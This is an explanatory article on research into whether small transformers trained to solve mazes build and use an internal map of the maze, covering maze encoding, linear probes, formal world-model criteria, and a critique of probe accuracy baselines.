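# Testing whether maze-solving transformers learn and use a model of the maze

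## How a transformer is trained to solve mazes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. In large language models, which are transformers, the symbols are pieces of text. Since 2023 researchers have also trained much smaller transformers on sequences that describe a maze, a start and a goal, followed by the correct route. With enough examples, such a network can write out routes through mazes that were not in its training data. It is not given a picture of the maze or programmed with a route-finding method. It learns whatever method it uses during training, so researchers have to examine its internals to find out what that method is. Much of this work looks for a *world model*, which is an internal representation that preserves the structure of the environment and that the network uses to produce its output.

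### Tokens, layers and output scores

The symbols are *tokens*. In a maze model, a token can be a cell of the grid, an arrow, a semicolon, or a marker that opens or closes part of the sequence. The network first replaces each token with its *embedding*, a list of numbers stored in a table and adjusted during training. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* that the raw input carries no spatial information, so before training, the tokens for two neighbouring cells are no more alike than those for two cells in opposite corners. A separate position encoding supplies each token's place in the sequence, which is unrelated to its place in the maze.

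A stack of *layers* then revises these numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process as a running sum. Each token has a vector, the *residual stream*, which begins as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its own result to it. A layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for one token at layer *l* as

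h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the residual stream, a the contribution of attention and f that of the feed-forward network. Because layers only add, a fact that an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. That is why the residual stream is a sensible place to look for a stored maze. The general name for the numbers a network computes while it processes an input is *activations*.

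Attention consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights, which add up to one, for that token and the ones before it. It then copies a weighted mixture of information from those tokens into the current token's residual stream. The feed-forward network works on one token at a time, so information can pass between tokens only through attention. For example, every semicolon in a maze description starts with the same embedding. If a semicolon's residual stream later holds facts about the two cells just before it, attention heads must have copied them there.

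After the last layer, the network converts the final residual stream into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is therefore about 20 times as probable.

Training uses *next-token prediction*. The network processes a complete example, maze and route together, and at each position assigns probabilities to the next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. An optimization procedure changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Much of a maze description is unpredictable because its parts come in random order, and researchers differ on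 whether to count errors there. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed two models, one penalized for errors across the whole sequence and the other only for errors on the path tokens.

To test a trained network, researchers give it everything that comes before the path. The network then produces a token, usually the one with the highest logit, and that token is added to the input for the next prediction. This repeats until the network produces the marker that ends the path. The result is called a *rollout*.

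### Why researchers use mazes

A short list of facts describes a maze completely: which cells connect, where the traveller is and where the goal is. These facts are the maze's *world state*, and the program that generates the maze records them exactly. Nobody can list all the facts that a passage of ordinary text describes, which makes it hard to say what a faithful internal representation of them would contain. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) say they chose mazes because humans can understand their structure and researchers can control their complexity. Small maze networks are also feasible to study with limited computing power, while pre-trained language models are much harder, as tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) noted in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, the informal research plan behind the early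 maze models.

Most of this research uses one software library, which Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*. Users can set the grid size, limit the number of forks, require a minimum path length and choose among several generating methods, so a researcher can train a network on one kind of maze and test it on another that differs in a known way. In *maze-dataset*, Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) count it as an advantage that a standard algorithm can find the shortest path through every maze, so no one has to label the answers by hand.

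### Making a maze and writing it down

The usual way to generate the mazes is *randomized depth-first search*. The algorithm starts in one cell of a grid with walls between all the cells. It picks a random unvisited neighbour, opens a passage to it, and moves there. When the current cell has no unvisited neighbours, it goes back along its trail to the most recent cell that still has one and continues from there. It stops when it has visited every cell.

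An open passage between two neighbouring cells is a *connection*. The method opens exactly one connection each time it reaches a new cell, so a full n × n maze has n² − 1 of them. It never opens a passage into a cell that it has already visited, so the maze contains no loops, and exactly one route without backtracking leads from any cell to any other. Suppose that on a 3×3 grid the search happens to visit the cells in the order (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (1,1), (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (2,2), where the first number is the row and the second the column. It never has to go back, and its eight connections form a single corridor:

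```
(0,0)──(0,1)──(0,2)
                │
(1,0)──(1,1)──(1,2)
  │
(2,0)──(2,1)──(2,2)
```

A different choice at (1,1) would have produced a fork. If the search had gone down to (2,1), then to (2,0) and up to (1,0), it would have been stuck with (2,2) still unvisited. It would have returned to (2,1) and opened a second way out of that cell, to (2,2).

Some datasets lack this tree shape. The library can create loops by opening extra connections at random. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) covers both depth-first mazes and a second type, in which a random 30 to 50 percent of the cells are walls and several routes may be equally short. Depth-first mazes have long paths, and their single right answer makes them easier to score.

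A transformer needs the maze as a sequence of tokens. In the standard format each cell is one token, so a 3×3 maze uses nine cell tokens. The sequence begins with the *adjacency list*, which names every connection of the maze in random order. Each connection takes four tokens: a cell, an arrow, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The origin, the target and the path follow. The library draws the origin and target at random and computes the path with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. For the corridor above, with origin (0,0) and target (2,0), one possible sequence is this:

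| Part | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency list | opening marker, (1,1) ↔ (1,0) ; (0,1) ↔ (0,2) ; (2,2) ↔ (2,1) ; (0,0) ↔ (0,1) ; (2,0) ↔ (1,0) ; (1,2) ↔ (0,2) ; (2,1) ↔ (2,0) ; (1,2) ↔ (1,1) ; closing marker | 34 |
| Origin | opening marker, (0,0), closing marker | 3 |
| Target | opening marker, (2,0), closing marker | 3 |
| Path | opening marker, (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (1,1) (1,0) (2,0), closing marker | 9 |

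In a test, the network receives the first 41 tokens, ending with the marker that opens the path. It has to produce the other eight, which are the path's seven cells (six steps) and the closing marker.

The sequence lists the connections between cells but not the walls. A 3×3 grid has twelve pairs of neighbouring cells, and the list includes eight of them, so the other four are walls. The order of the list carries no information about the maze. The eight connections can come in 40,320 orders, and either cell of a connection can come first, so more than ten million different prompts describe this one maze. A network that handles them all has to depend on which cells occur together. The semicolons have fixed positions. If the opening marker is at position 0, they are at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 32, one directly after each connection.

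The current version of the library can turn a maze into text in more than 5.8 million ways, some of which split a cell into two tokens, one for the row and one for the column. Most studies of maze models use one token per cell, so their findings about where a network stores a maze may depend on that format.

A network can produce any token at any point, including one that moves through a wall. As tilmanr and colleagues observe, only the examples in the training data discourage it from jumping around the grid. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call a rollout exactly correct if it follows the shortest path without deviation, and valid if it never passes through a wall, even if it doubles back. They record separately whether it ends on the target. In the example maze, the rollout (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) ends on the target after two steps but goes through the wall between (0,0) and (1,0). A network might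 write this if it had learned which cells are neighbours on the grid but nothing about this particular maze. On 6×6 depth-first mazes, the stronger of their two models ended on the target in 99.2% of rollouts, but only 84.0% were valid.

### A layout in the prompt and a layout in the training data

In the maze task, the prompt contains the whole layout, and the layout changes with every example. Exact duplicates hardly ever occur, even in large datasets, according to the library's paper, so storing whole mazes in the network's weights would be of little use. If the network has an internal map, it has to build that map from the adjacency list each time.

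In the second task, by contrast, the map is the same in every example but is never shown. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as north or southwest, and an end marker. The taxi records contain only pickup and dropoff points, so the researchers generated the routes themselves as shortest paths, shortest paths with some noise, or random walks. The random-walk set alone has 91 million sequences. Any map the network has must be in its weights, pieced together from many rides that each cover a small part of the city.

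The tasks also differ in how hard it is to keep track of the traveller. A maze path lists each cell, so the latest token gives the current position. A taxi ride lists only the turns, so to know which turns are legal at the next corner, the network needs to combine the origin with every direction since, or keep a running estimate of where the taxi is. An illegal turn can come from either a fault in the map or a mistake about the taxi's position.

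In both tasks, good routes are weaker evidence of an internal map than they first appear. A network could produce the six-step route through the example maze without a map. At each step, it could find the current cell in the adjacency list and copy the cell on the other side of the arrow, ignoring the cell it just left and stopping at the target. This rule solves any corridor if the origin is at one end, but it fails where there are forks. tilmanr and colleagues proposed a similar solver as a baseline, which obeys the walls, never turns back and guesses at each fork. On a route with three two-way forks, it would succeed one time in eight. A network that does much better must be doing more than this, but it could still be using shortcuts, such as remembered solutions to patterns that recur across mazes.

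This difficulty has already led to a disagreement about the street task. Vafa and colleagues judged from the routes that their models had not recovered the map of Manhattan. But in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk model and reported a highly faithful map. Their explanation is that different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so routes alone cannot show whether a network holds the layout internally and uses it to choose its steps or produces good paths in some other way.

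## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The disagreement about the Manhattan model is partly over what it means to have a map. Vafa and colleagues looked for the map in the routes, while Beckmann and colleagues looked for it in the activations, and a network can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Research on maze models has the same ambiguity. Someone who says that a network has a model of the maze may mean any of four things. This table lists them in order, from the one that implies the least about the network's internals to the one that implies the most.

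| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The network solves mazes | Correct rollouts on mazes that are not in the training data | Whether it stores the maze anywhere |
| Researchers can decode the maze from its activations | A simple readout that recovers the connections of new mazes | Whether the stored maze affects the route |
| The network uses the maze that researchers decode | Edits to the stored maze that change the route in the way the edited maze requires | Whether the network can work out where a move leads |
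| The network can work out what its moves do to the world state | Activations that change from the right current state to the right next state when a move comes in | How many moves ahead it can do this, and whether it does so when it chooses a route |

To decode a maze, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a fact about the maze, such as whether two cells connect, from a network's activations. Even a probe that passes the necessary control experiments shows only that the activations contain this information. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate this with someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. An observer with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

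To show that a network uses the stored maze, researchers need an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations during a run. Millière and Buckner connect this to a standard account of causation in the philosophy of science, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Almost any large edit will change a network's output, so it matters how the output changes. If a researcher adds a connection to the stored maze that opens a shortcut, the network should take it. If the route just goes wrong, the edit may have damaged something unrelated to the maze.

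The claim about moves is harder to test in mazes than in the taxi task. A maze path lists every cell, so a maze network can complete it without working out where a move leads, unless it plans several steps before writing the first. The taxi network has only the turns to go by, so it has to work out each new intersection. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the activation pattern for one intersection, feeding in a move, and measuring which intersection's pattern grew most. Out of more than 4,500 candidate intersections, it was the correct next one for 76.6% of the streets they tested.

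### The definition in the maze study

Spies and colleagues define world models, following Millière and Buckner, as "structure-preserving, causally efficacious representations of properties of [a model's] input domain". A representation preserves structure if the relations in the maze, such as which cells connect, have counterparts inside the network. It is causally efficacious if it affects what the network does. The maze must therefore be both decodable from the network and used by it. The definition leaves open, among other things, how simple the readout has to be and how much of the network's output has to depend on the stored maze.

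Millière and Buckner also give three conditions, taken from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that an activation pattern represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, it must influence behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and the network must be able to misrepresent the thing. The third condition leads to a prediction for maze networks. If the stored maze contains a connection that is missing from the prompt, the network should sometimes take a route through the wall there. A wrong route that matches a wrong stored maze is stronger evidence than another correct route, because a network that only copied connections from the prompt would not produce it.

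### A formal version

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these ideas into conditions that experimenters can check one at a time. They treat the network as a function f and cut it in two at some intermediate layer:

```
X ──f₁──► Z ──f₂──► Y
▲         │
α         g
│         ▼
W ──φ₁──► M
```

| Symbol | Meaning | In a maze network |
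|---|---|---|
| W | The world behind the data | The maze, the start, the goal and the traveller's position |
| α | The observation function, which turns the world into input | The program that writes the maze as tokens |
| X | The input | The token sequence |
| f₁ | The part of the network before the cut | The first few layers |
| Z | The activations at the cut | The residual streams of all tokens after those layers |
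| f₂ | The part of the network after the cut | The remaining layers |
| Y | The output | The scores for the next token |
| M | The world model, a simplified description of the world | For each pair of neighbouring cells, whether they connect |
| g | The readout, which goes from Z to M | A linear probe |
| φ₁ | The modelling function, which goes directly from W to M | The generator's own record of the connections |

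The activations Z contain the world model M if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where the small circle means that the function on its right comes first. There are two ways to get from a maze to a list of its connections. One is to look them up in the generator's record. The other is to write the maze as tokens, run the first part of the network and apply the readout. The condition holds if both give the same answer for every maze. Real networks are never perfect, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They add that a network with an approximate match may be combining a world model with unrelated rules of thumb.

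The readout g must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance, usually linear functions. Without this restriction, almost any network would qualify as having a model of the maze. A sufficiently powerful readout could recover the prompt from the activations and construct the maze itself, so its success would be evidence about the readout rather than the network. Li and colleagues also want φ₁ to be simple, or at least understandable to a person, which is difficult for a world such as "the writer's emotions" but easy for a maze.

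The condition does not require correct output. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and they see no use in calling such a table a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, define recovery of a world model in terms of the network's outputs.

### Whether the prompt already contains the maze

If X already contains M in an easily readable form, finding M in the activations does not show that the network computed it. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no function h of the same simple class, applied directly to X, satisfies h = g ∘ f₁. They warn that this condition is easy to fail. Word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country, so a linear readout of geography from a language model may recover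 only what was in the data.

Maze prompts look like a clear failure, because the adjacency list names every connection. But a linear readout of the raw tokens can only give each token at each position a weight, add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold. The following example, which is not from Li and colleagues, shows that this is not enough to tell whether a given connection is in the maze. It uses two 3×3 mazes. Both are single corridors from the top left cell to the centre, and they spiral in opposite directions:

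```
     Maze 1               Maze 2

  a ── b ── •          a    b ── •
            │          │    │    │
  d ── c    •          d    c    •
  │         │          │         │
  • ── • ── •          • ── • ── •
```

The mazes have six connections in common. They differ only in the square of cells a, b, c and d, where Maze 1 has the connections ab and cd and Maze 2 has ad and cb. Suppose that the adjacency list starts with these two connections, in either order, and that the rest of the prompt is always the same. That gives four prompts:

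| Maze | Start of the list | First cell | Second cell | Third cell | Fourth cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab, cd | a | b | c | d |
| 1 | cd, ab | c | d | a | b |
| 2 | ad, cb | a | d | c | b |
| 2 | cb, ad | c | b | a | d |

In the two prompts for Maze 1, the first and third cells are each a once and c once, and the second and fourth are each b once and d once. The same is true of the two prompts for Maze 2. The two totals for Maze 1 therefore have the same sum as the two totals for Maze 2, whatever the weights are. A readout that detects the connection ab would need both totals for Maze 1 to be above the threshold and both totals for Maze 2 to be below it, which is impossible because the sums are equal.

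If a linear probe can read from the activations whether a maze contains the connection ab, the network has at least learned to pair cells, that is, to register that a and b occur in the same connection, wherever it appears in the list. This is a modest achievement, since a program that searches the prompt for "a ↔ b" can do the same without being able to find a route.

The answer also depends on which fact the probe predicts. A weighted sum of the raw tokens is enough to tell whether the *first* connection in the list is ab. Cells a and b each add one point if they occur in that connection, so only ab scores two. Spies and colleagues decode connections in a similarly local way, reading each one at the semicolon directly after it, where first-layer attention heads combine information about the two cells. A readout of the raw tokens just before the semicolon would also identify the connection,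 so the main question about their result is whether the network later uses the information gathered there.

### Emergent and causal world models

A world model can also be trivial because the task requires it. A network that outputs the sentiment of a review will contain information about sentiment shortly before the output. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function h from Y to M satisfies h ∘ f₂ = g, meaning that the same information cannot be read just as easily from the output. They do not mean that it appears suddenly during training, another common use of the word. The layout of a maze passes this test, because the scores for the next cell do not show whether two cells in a far corner connect. A taxi network's record of which turns are legal at the current corner would probably fail, because the network learns from legal rides to give illegal turns low scores,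 so its output contains the same information.

A world model can be both learned and emergent and still have no effect. The activations Z might have two parts, with the maze in one part and the later layers reading only the other. Li and colleagues therefore add a condition for a *causal* world model, which comes in two strengths. The model is causally complete if there is a function φ₂ from M to Y such that

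φ₂ ∘ g = f₂

In that case M alone determines the output. For a maze network, M would have to include the connections, the goal and the traveller's position, and the order of the adjacency list could not affect the output. Li and colleagues think that some networks for small artificial tasks may meet this standard but that ChatGPT is unlikely to.

The weaker version concerns one aspect of the output, A, which a function h extracts from Y. It requires

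h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

where φ₂ now goes from M to A, and the aspect has to vary between inputs. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the text. When the researchers fixed that neuron at zero the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one the text was positive. The neuron determined the tone of the output but not the exact characters. In a maze network, A could be whether the route goes from a to b.

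On ordinary inputs this equation is too easy to satisfy. Suppose that a network solves every maze and that a probe decodes every maze from its activations. The maze determines the correct route, so the output is a function of what the probe decodes, even if the later layers ignore the part of Z that the probe reads. The equation then adds nothing to the claims that the network solves mazes and that researchers can decode them. It becomes a real test once a researcher edits Z so that the stored maze no longer matches the prompt. Such edits create activations that no real input would produce, and Li and colleagues recommend testing the equation on activations of this kind.

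A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a researcher changes the residual stream of one token at one layer, the other tokens still hold the original facts, and later layers can copy those facts back. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why edits to a network that plays the board game Othello worked better at several layers than at one.

They also define a *local* world model, which holds only for some states of the world. A network that stores 6×6 mazes accurately but not larger ones would have a local world model.

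### What the formal version leaves out

Li and colleagues restrict their criteria to states to keep the definition minimal. A network can meet all of the criteria without being able to simulate what an action does, and they leave that ability to future work. The restriction causes little trouble for mazes, because the connections differ from one maze to the next and a readout can be right or wrong about each connection.

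It matters more for Manhattan, because the streets are the same on every ride. A readout of the street map would have to give the same answer every time, and a function that ignores the activations can do that. Only the taxi's position and destination vary, so the criteria can test only these. The network's knowledge of the streets shows in how its stored position changes after each turn. Beckmann and colleagues test this by feeding in an intersection and a move, so their test provides evidence for something the formal criteria do not yet cover.

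### Two meanings of "causal world model"

When Spies and colleagues say that transformers use causal world models, they mean that the representation has effects inside the network, so editing it changes the route. In research on agents, the phrase usually means a model of cause and effect in the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) use it this way in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They report a formal result that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, regardless of its architecture or training.

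A system can use stored information without having a model of what its actions do. The temperature reading in a thermostat switches the heating on and off, but the thermostat contains no model of how heating warms a room. A network could also hold accurate information about what every move does while its later layers do not use it. If switching on a stored connection changes the route, that connection affects the network's output, but the network may still not represent the effects of its moves. The result about robust agents does not settle the matter for maze networks, because they may not be robust. One of the two that Spies and colleagues studied fails on mazes with more connections than its training mazes had.

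The maze study blurs the distinction. Spies and colleagues explain "structure-preserving" as reflecting the causal structure of the environment, which concerns what the representation is about, and "causally efficacious" as being of use to the network, which concerns what the representation does. Their interventions test whether the network uses the representation. The two are close in a maze, though, because a connection between two cells is a fact about which moves are possible.

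### Correspondence and exploitation

Many philosophers of mind hold that an internal state can represent part of the world by *structural correspondence*, meaning that internal items can be matched to external ones so that the relations among the internal items preserve the relations among the external ones. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is active when the rat is in a particular location, and the cells for adjacent locations have strong excitatory links. The pattern of links between cells therefore matches the pattern of distances between locations.

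Correspondences of this kind are so common that finding one proves little. The system also has to *exploit* the correspondence. Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides this requirement into two conditions. Causal sensitivity means that later processing depends on the internal relations. Shea's counterexample is a brain whose neurons differ slightly in colour. The shades might match some pattern in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Success relevance means that the system does its task well because the correspondence holds. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

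Causal sensitivity in this sense requires the network to use relations between internal items, not just the items one at a time. A maze network might store each connection as a separate switch, and turning one on could change the route even if the network treated the switches as an unordered list. For the switches to work as a map, later layers have to treat connections ab and bc as meeting at b. Researchers could test this by adding two connections that are useful only together. Beckmann and colleagues say that the Manhattan model meets the conditions of correspondence and exploitation, and they support exploitation with an experiment that changed the taxi's stored position. That experiment edits one position at a time, so it bears less directly on the relations between intersections than their test of where each move leads.

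Success relevance raises the possibility that a network exploits its match with something other than the world. Williams worries that a language model's representation of colours may match real colours only because the statistics of colour words match them too, and that the model relies on the statistics. He proposes strengthening or weakening each match separately and comparing the effects on performance. For mazes, the alternative to the layout is the adjacency list. Researchers can easily separate the two by shuffling the list, which leaves the maze unchanged. If a representation stays the same when the list is shuffled, it matches the layout rather than the particular list.

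According to Williams, success depends on what training rewarded. A network that has only learned to predict tokens succeeds when it gives high probability to likely ones, whether or not they are true. In the maze data, the next token on the path is always the next correct step, so the standards of prediction and correctness agree. They differ for a taxi network that learned from random walks, which succeeds by wandering rather than by taking a direct route.

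Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success at all. On Yetman's account, an internal state is a representation if it carries information the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman leaves open whether all of these conditions are also necessary. Robust behaviour can be reliably bad. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, but it would be odd to deny that they have a map. Similarly, a taxi network that makes illegal turns could still have a map of Manhattan, provided its errors are the ones its stored map and stored position would lead it to make.

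## Reading the maze out with linear probes

In December 2023 Ivanitskiy and colleagues reported that they could reconstruct a whole maze from the activations at a single token. They used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold. Later researchers, some from the same group, looked at other tokens and used other methods. The 2023 study is still the best example of how probing works, and it also shows how easy it is to overrate a good probe score.

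### The two models

The researchers trained many networks with different settings and studied two of them closely. They trained the first, called hallway, only on mazes without forks, in which every cell has at most two connections. They trained the second, jirpy, on forking mazes of several sizes, so it had to learn which way to turn.

| | hallway | jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Training mazes | Corridors without forks | Mazes with several forks |
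| Different training examples | 3 million | 5 million |
| Layers | 6 | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 16 |
| Length of each residual stream vector | 128 | 256 |
| Parameters | About 1.2 million | About 9.6 million |
| Errors penalized in training | Whole sequence | Path only |

The paper's appendix swaps the parameter counts for hallway and jirpy, which must be a mistake. A standard transformer layer with vectors of length d has about 12d² weights, 4d² in the attention heads and 8d² in the feed-forward network. This comes to 6 × 12 × 128², or 1.18 million, for hallway and 12 × 12 × 256², or 9.44 million, for jirpy. The embedding tables add a little to each. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues about the same two networks, gives the counts in the right order.

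### From activations to a drawing of the maze

The researchers first chose which token to probe. They picked the marker that opens the path because it comes last in the prompt. Tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so this is the only token in the prompt whose residual stream can contain information from all the others.

The next choice is which layer to probe. A fact may be easy to read after one layer and hard to read after another, so the researchers trained a separate set of probes on each layer and compared the sets.

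In each layer, they trained one probe for each of the four sides of each cell to predict whether there is a wall on that side. In the earlier example of a 3×3 corridor, the correct answers for cell (0,0) are walls above, below and to the left, and an opening to the right. A 6×6 maze needs 36 × 4 = 144 probes per layer, or 1,728 for all twelve layers of jirpy.

Each probe is a vector p of the same length as the residual stream vector R. It predicts a wall if

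R · p > 0.5

where the dot product R · p is the sum obtained by multiplying each number in R by the corresponding number in p. As an invented example with three numbers instead of 256, suppose that R is (2, −1, 0.5) and p is (0.3, −0.2, 0.4). The dot product is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0, so the probe predicts a wall. Training adjusts the numbers in p until the predictions match the true mazes as well as possible. The network itself stays unchanged.

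Finally, the researchers redraw the maze from all the predictions and compare it with the original. Two probes cover each boundary between neighboring cells, one from either side, and their predictions can conflict. For example, the probe for the right side of (0,0) may predict a wall where the probe for the left side of (0,1) predicts an opening.

The prompt lists connections rather than walls, but this makes no difference to a linear probe, since a dot product of 0.5 or less predicts that the connection exists. The network's task is still hard, because a weighted sum of the raw tokens cannot detect even one particular connection in a shuffled list, as the two spiral mazes showed. The network has to produce a single vector from which a linear probe can read whether each of the 60 pairs of neighbouring cells is connected.

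### The layer where the maze is easiest to read

In jirpy, the probes were most accurate at layer 2, and their accuracy fell in later layers. Among the networks in the study that solved mazes well and had probe accuracies above 90%, the probes were most accurate at layer 2 in four in five networks and at layer 3 in the rest. In networks that solved mazes poorly, the maze often became readable only in later layers, and probe accuracy never exceeded 80%.

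An early peak makes sense because one attention step can bring the two cells of a connection together at one token, and another can carry the result to the path marker. Before the experiments, tilmanr and colleagues predicted that a network would need at least two layers of attention to take account of a maze's connections, as opposed to the grid that all mazes share.

The decline after layer 2 is harder to interpret. Later layers may replace the layout with information about the route, or keep the layout in a form that a linear probe does not detect. They can also read connections directly from other tokens, so the copy at the path marker may not matter much.

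### What a fixed guess would score

A probe score of 80% or 90% is hard to judge without knowing how well a readout could do if it ignored the activations. For the probes used here, such a readout could score above 50%.

A 6×6 grid has 30 horizontal and 30 vertical pairs of neighbouring cells. A maze that connects all 36 cells without loops has 35 connections, so 35 of the 60 pairs are open and 25 are separated by a wall. (The sample prompt that tilmanr and colleagues printed for a 6×6 maze lists 35 connections.) Since two probes cover each pair, 120 of the 144 probes concern the inside of the maze, and the correct answer is "open" for 70 of them. The other 24 probes, six on each side of the grid, concern the outer boundary, which is always a wall.

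A readout that gives the same answers for every maze, "wall" at the boundary and "open" everywhere else, is therefore right 24 + 70 = 94 times out of 144, or 65% of the time. Ivanitskiy and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their appendix, noting that a quarter of the probes on edge cells and half of those on corner cells can be perfectly accurate by always predicting a wall.

To see how well the probes read the actual maze, one can subtract the 24 boundary probes. If these are always right, an overall accuracy A corresponds to an inner accuracy of

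(144A − 24) / 120

The table applies this to a few cases.

| Readout | Boundary, 24 probes | Inside, 120 probes | All 144 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "wall" | 24 correct | 50 correct (42%) | 74 correct (51%) |
| "Wall" at the boundary, "open" inside | 24 correct | 70 correct (58%) | 94 correct (65%) |
| Probes with 80% overall | 24 correct | 91 correct (76%) | 115 correct (80%) |
| Probes with 90% overall | 24 correct | 106 correct (88%) | 130 correct (90%) |

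The best networks remain well above the fixed guess after this correction, so their activations contain information about the particular maze. But the probes recover the maze less completely than the overall score suggests. With an inner accuracy of 88%, about 7 of the 60 pairs are wrong in a typical maze. If the errors were independent, only about one maze in 2,000 would be recovered without a mistake, and recovering half of all mazes perfectly would require an inner accuracy of nearly 99%.

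A single error matters because the mazes have no loops. A missing connection splits the redrawn maze in two, and an extra one creates a loop that may be a false shortcut. A ten-step route needs ten connections, and at 88% accuracy the redrawn maze would contain all ten only 28% of the time. jirpy wrote the exact shortest path in 82.4% of 6×6 depth-first mazes. A network whose connections can be read out with about 90% accuracy could not match this using the redrawn maze alone. It would need more accurate information from activations that the probes miss or from the connections in the prompt.

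The figure of 65% applies only to mazes that connect every cell. In a sparser 6×6 maze with 20 connections, always answering "wall" is right 72% of the time. Some positions may be open more often than others. At a corner, at least one of the two possible connections must be open. A probe can learn the more common answer for its own position because the residual streams at the path marker share a component that the probe can use as a constant. The best fixed guess for fully connected 6×6 mazes is therefore right at least 65% of the time, and possibly more often.

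A clear report of a maze probe would leave out the boundary and count each inner pair once. As a baseline, it would give the score of the best fixed guess on the same mazes. It would report accuracy separately for walls and openings, since a readout that always answers "open" finds every opening and no walls. It would also state how many mazes the probes reconstruct without error. Other checks are needed to test whether the probe itself has learned to do part of the computation.

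### Networks in which the probes found no maze

The probes found no clear linear representation of the maze in hallway. In the poster, Ivanitskiy and colleagues conclude that a network develops a world model when trained to solve mazes, but not when trained only to follow paths. This is plausible, because a network can follow a corridor by copying the next cell from the adjacency list. One of hallway's attention heads concentrates on cells one open step away from the current cell, which is consistent with this method.

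However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of forks, because hallway also has half as many layers as jirpy, vectors half as long and about an eighth of the parameters. Its training also penalized errors in the adjacency list, while jirpy could use all its capacity for the path. Even on its own task, hallway wrote the exact path for only 38.3% of 6×6 corridors and avoided crossing walls in 54.3%. The paper suggests that the short prompts may have been unfamiliar, but hallway did slightly worse on 7×7 corridors, at 36.3% and 50.8%. To find out whether forks make the difference, researchers would have to train two networks of the same size with the same penalty, one on corridors and one on forking mazes.

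In the larger set of networks, some solved mazes well even though linear probes could not recover the maze at the path marker, so good performance does not require a maze that is linearly readable there. The very best networks did have a readable maze, however. Only vector length and training time seemed to correlate with better performance, and the researchers considered those correlations too weak to support strong conclusions.

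The other networks may still have had an internal maze, stored at other tokens. A network does not need to collect every connection at the path marker, since the tokens of the path can use attention to get information from anywhere in the prompt. In the networks that Spies and colleagues studied later, information about each connection was at the semicolon after it. A probe on the path marker could miss a maze spread across 35 semicolons.

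The probed activations might also encode the maze in a different form from the one the probe is trained to predict. This happened with a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes failed to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, but they could predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network made moves for both colours, and its activations recorded the pieces relative to the current player.

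*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes a similar result in an eight-layer transformer trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. The transformer's activations are organized around the rows, columns and boxes to which the rules apply, rather than around individual cells. By analogy, a maze network could store longer stretches of the maze, and tilmanr and colleagues suggested that networks might learn to treat long corridors as units. Using one probe per wall assumes that the network stores the maze wall by wall. Spies and colleagues criticize linear probes more generally because they can only test for facts that the researcher has chosen in advance.

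### The grid in the token embeddings

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also looked at the token embeddings, which have no spatial structure before training. After training, the distance between two cells' embeddings was correlated with the distance between the cells on the grid, for cells that were close together. They measured both distances by adding up the differences along each coordinate.

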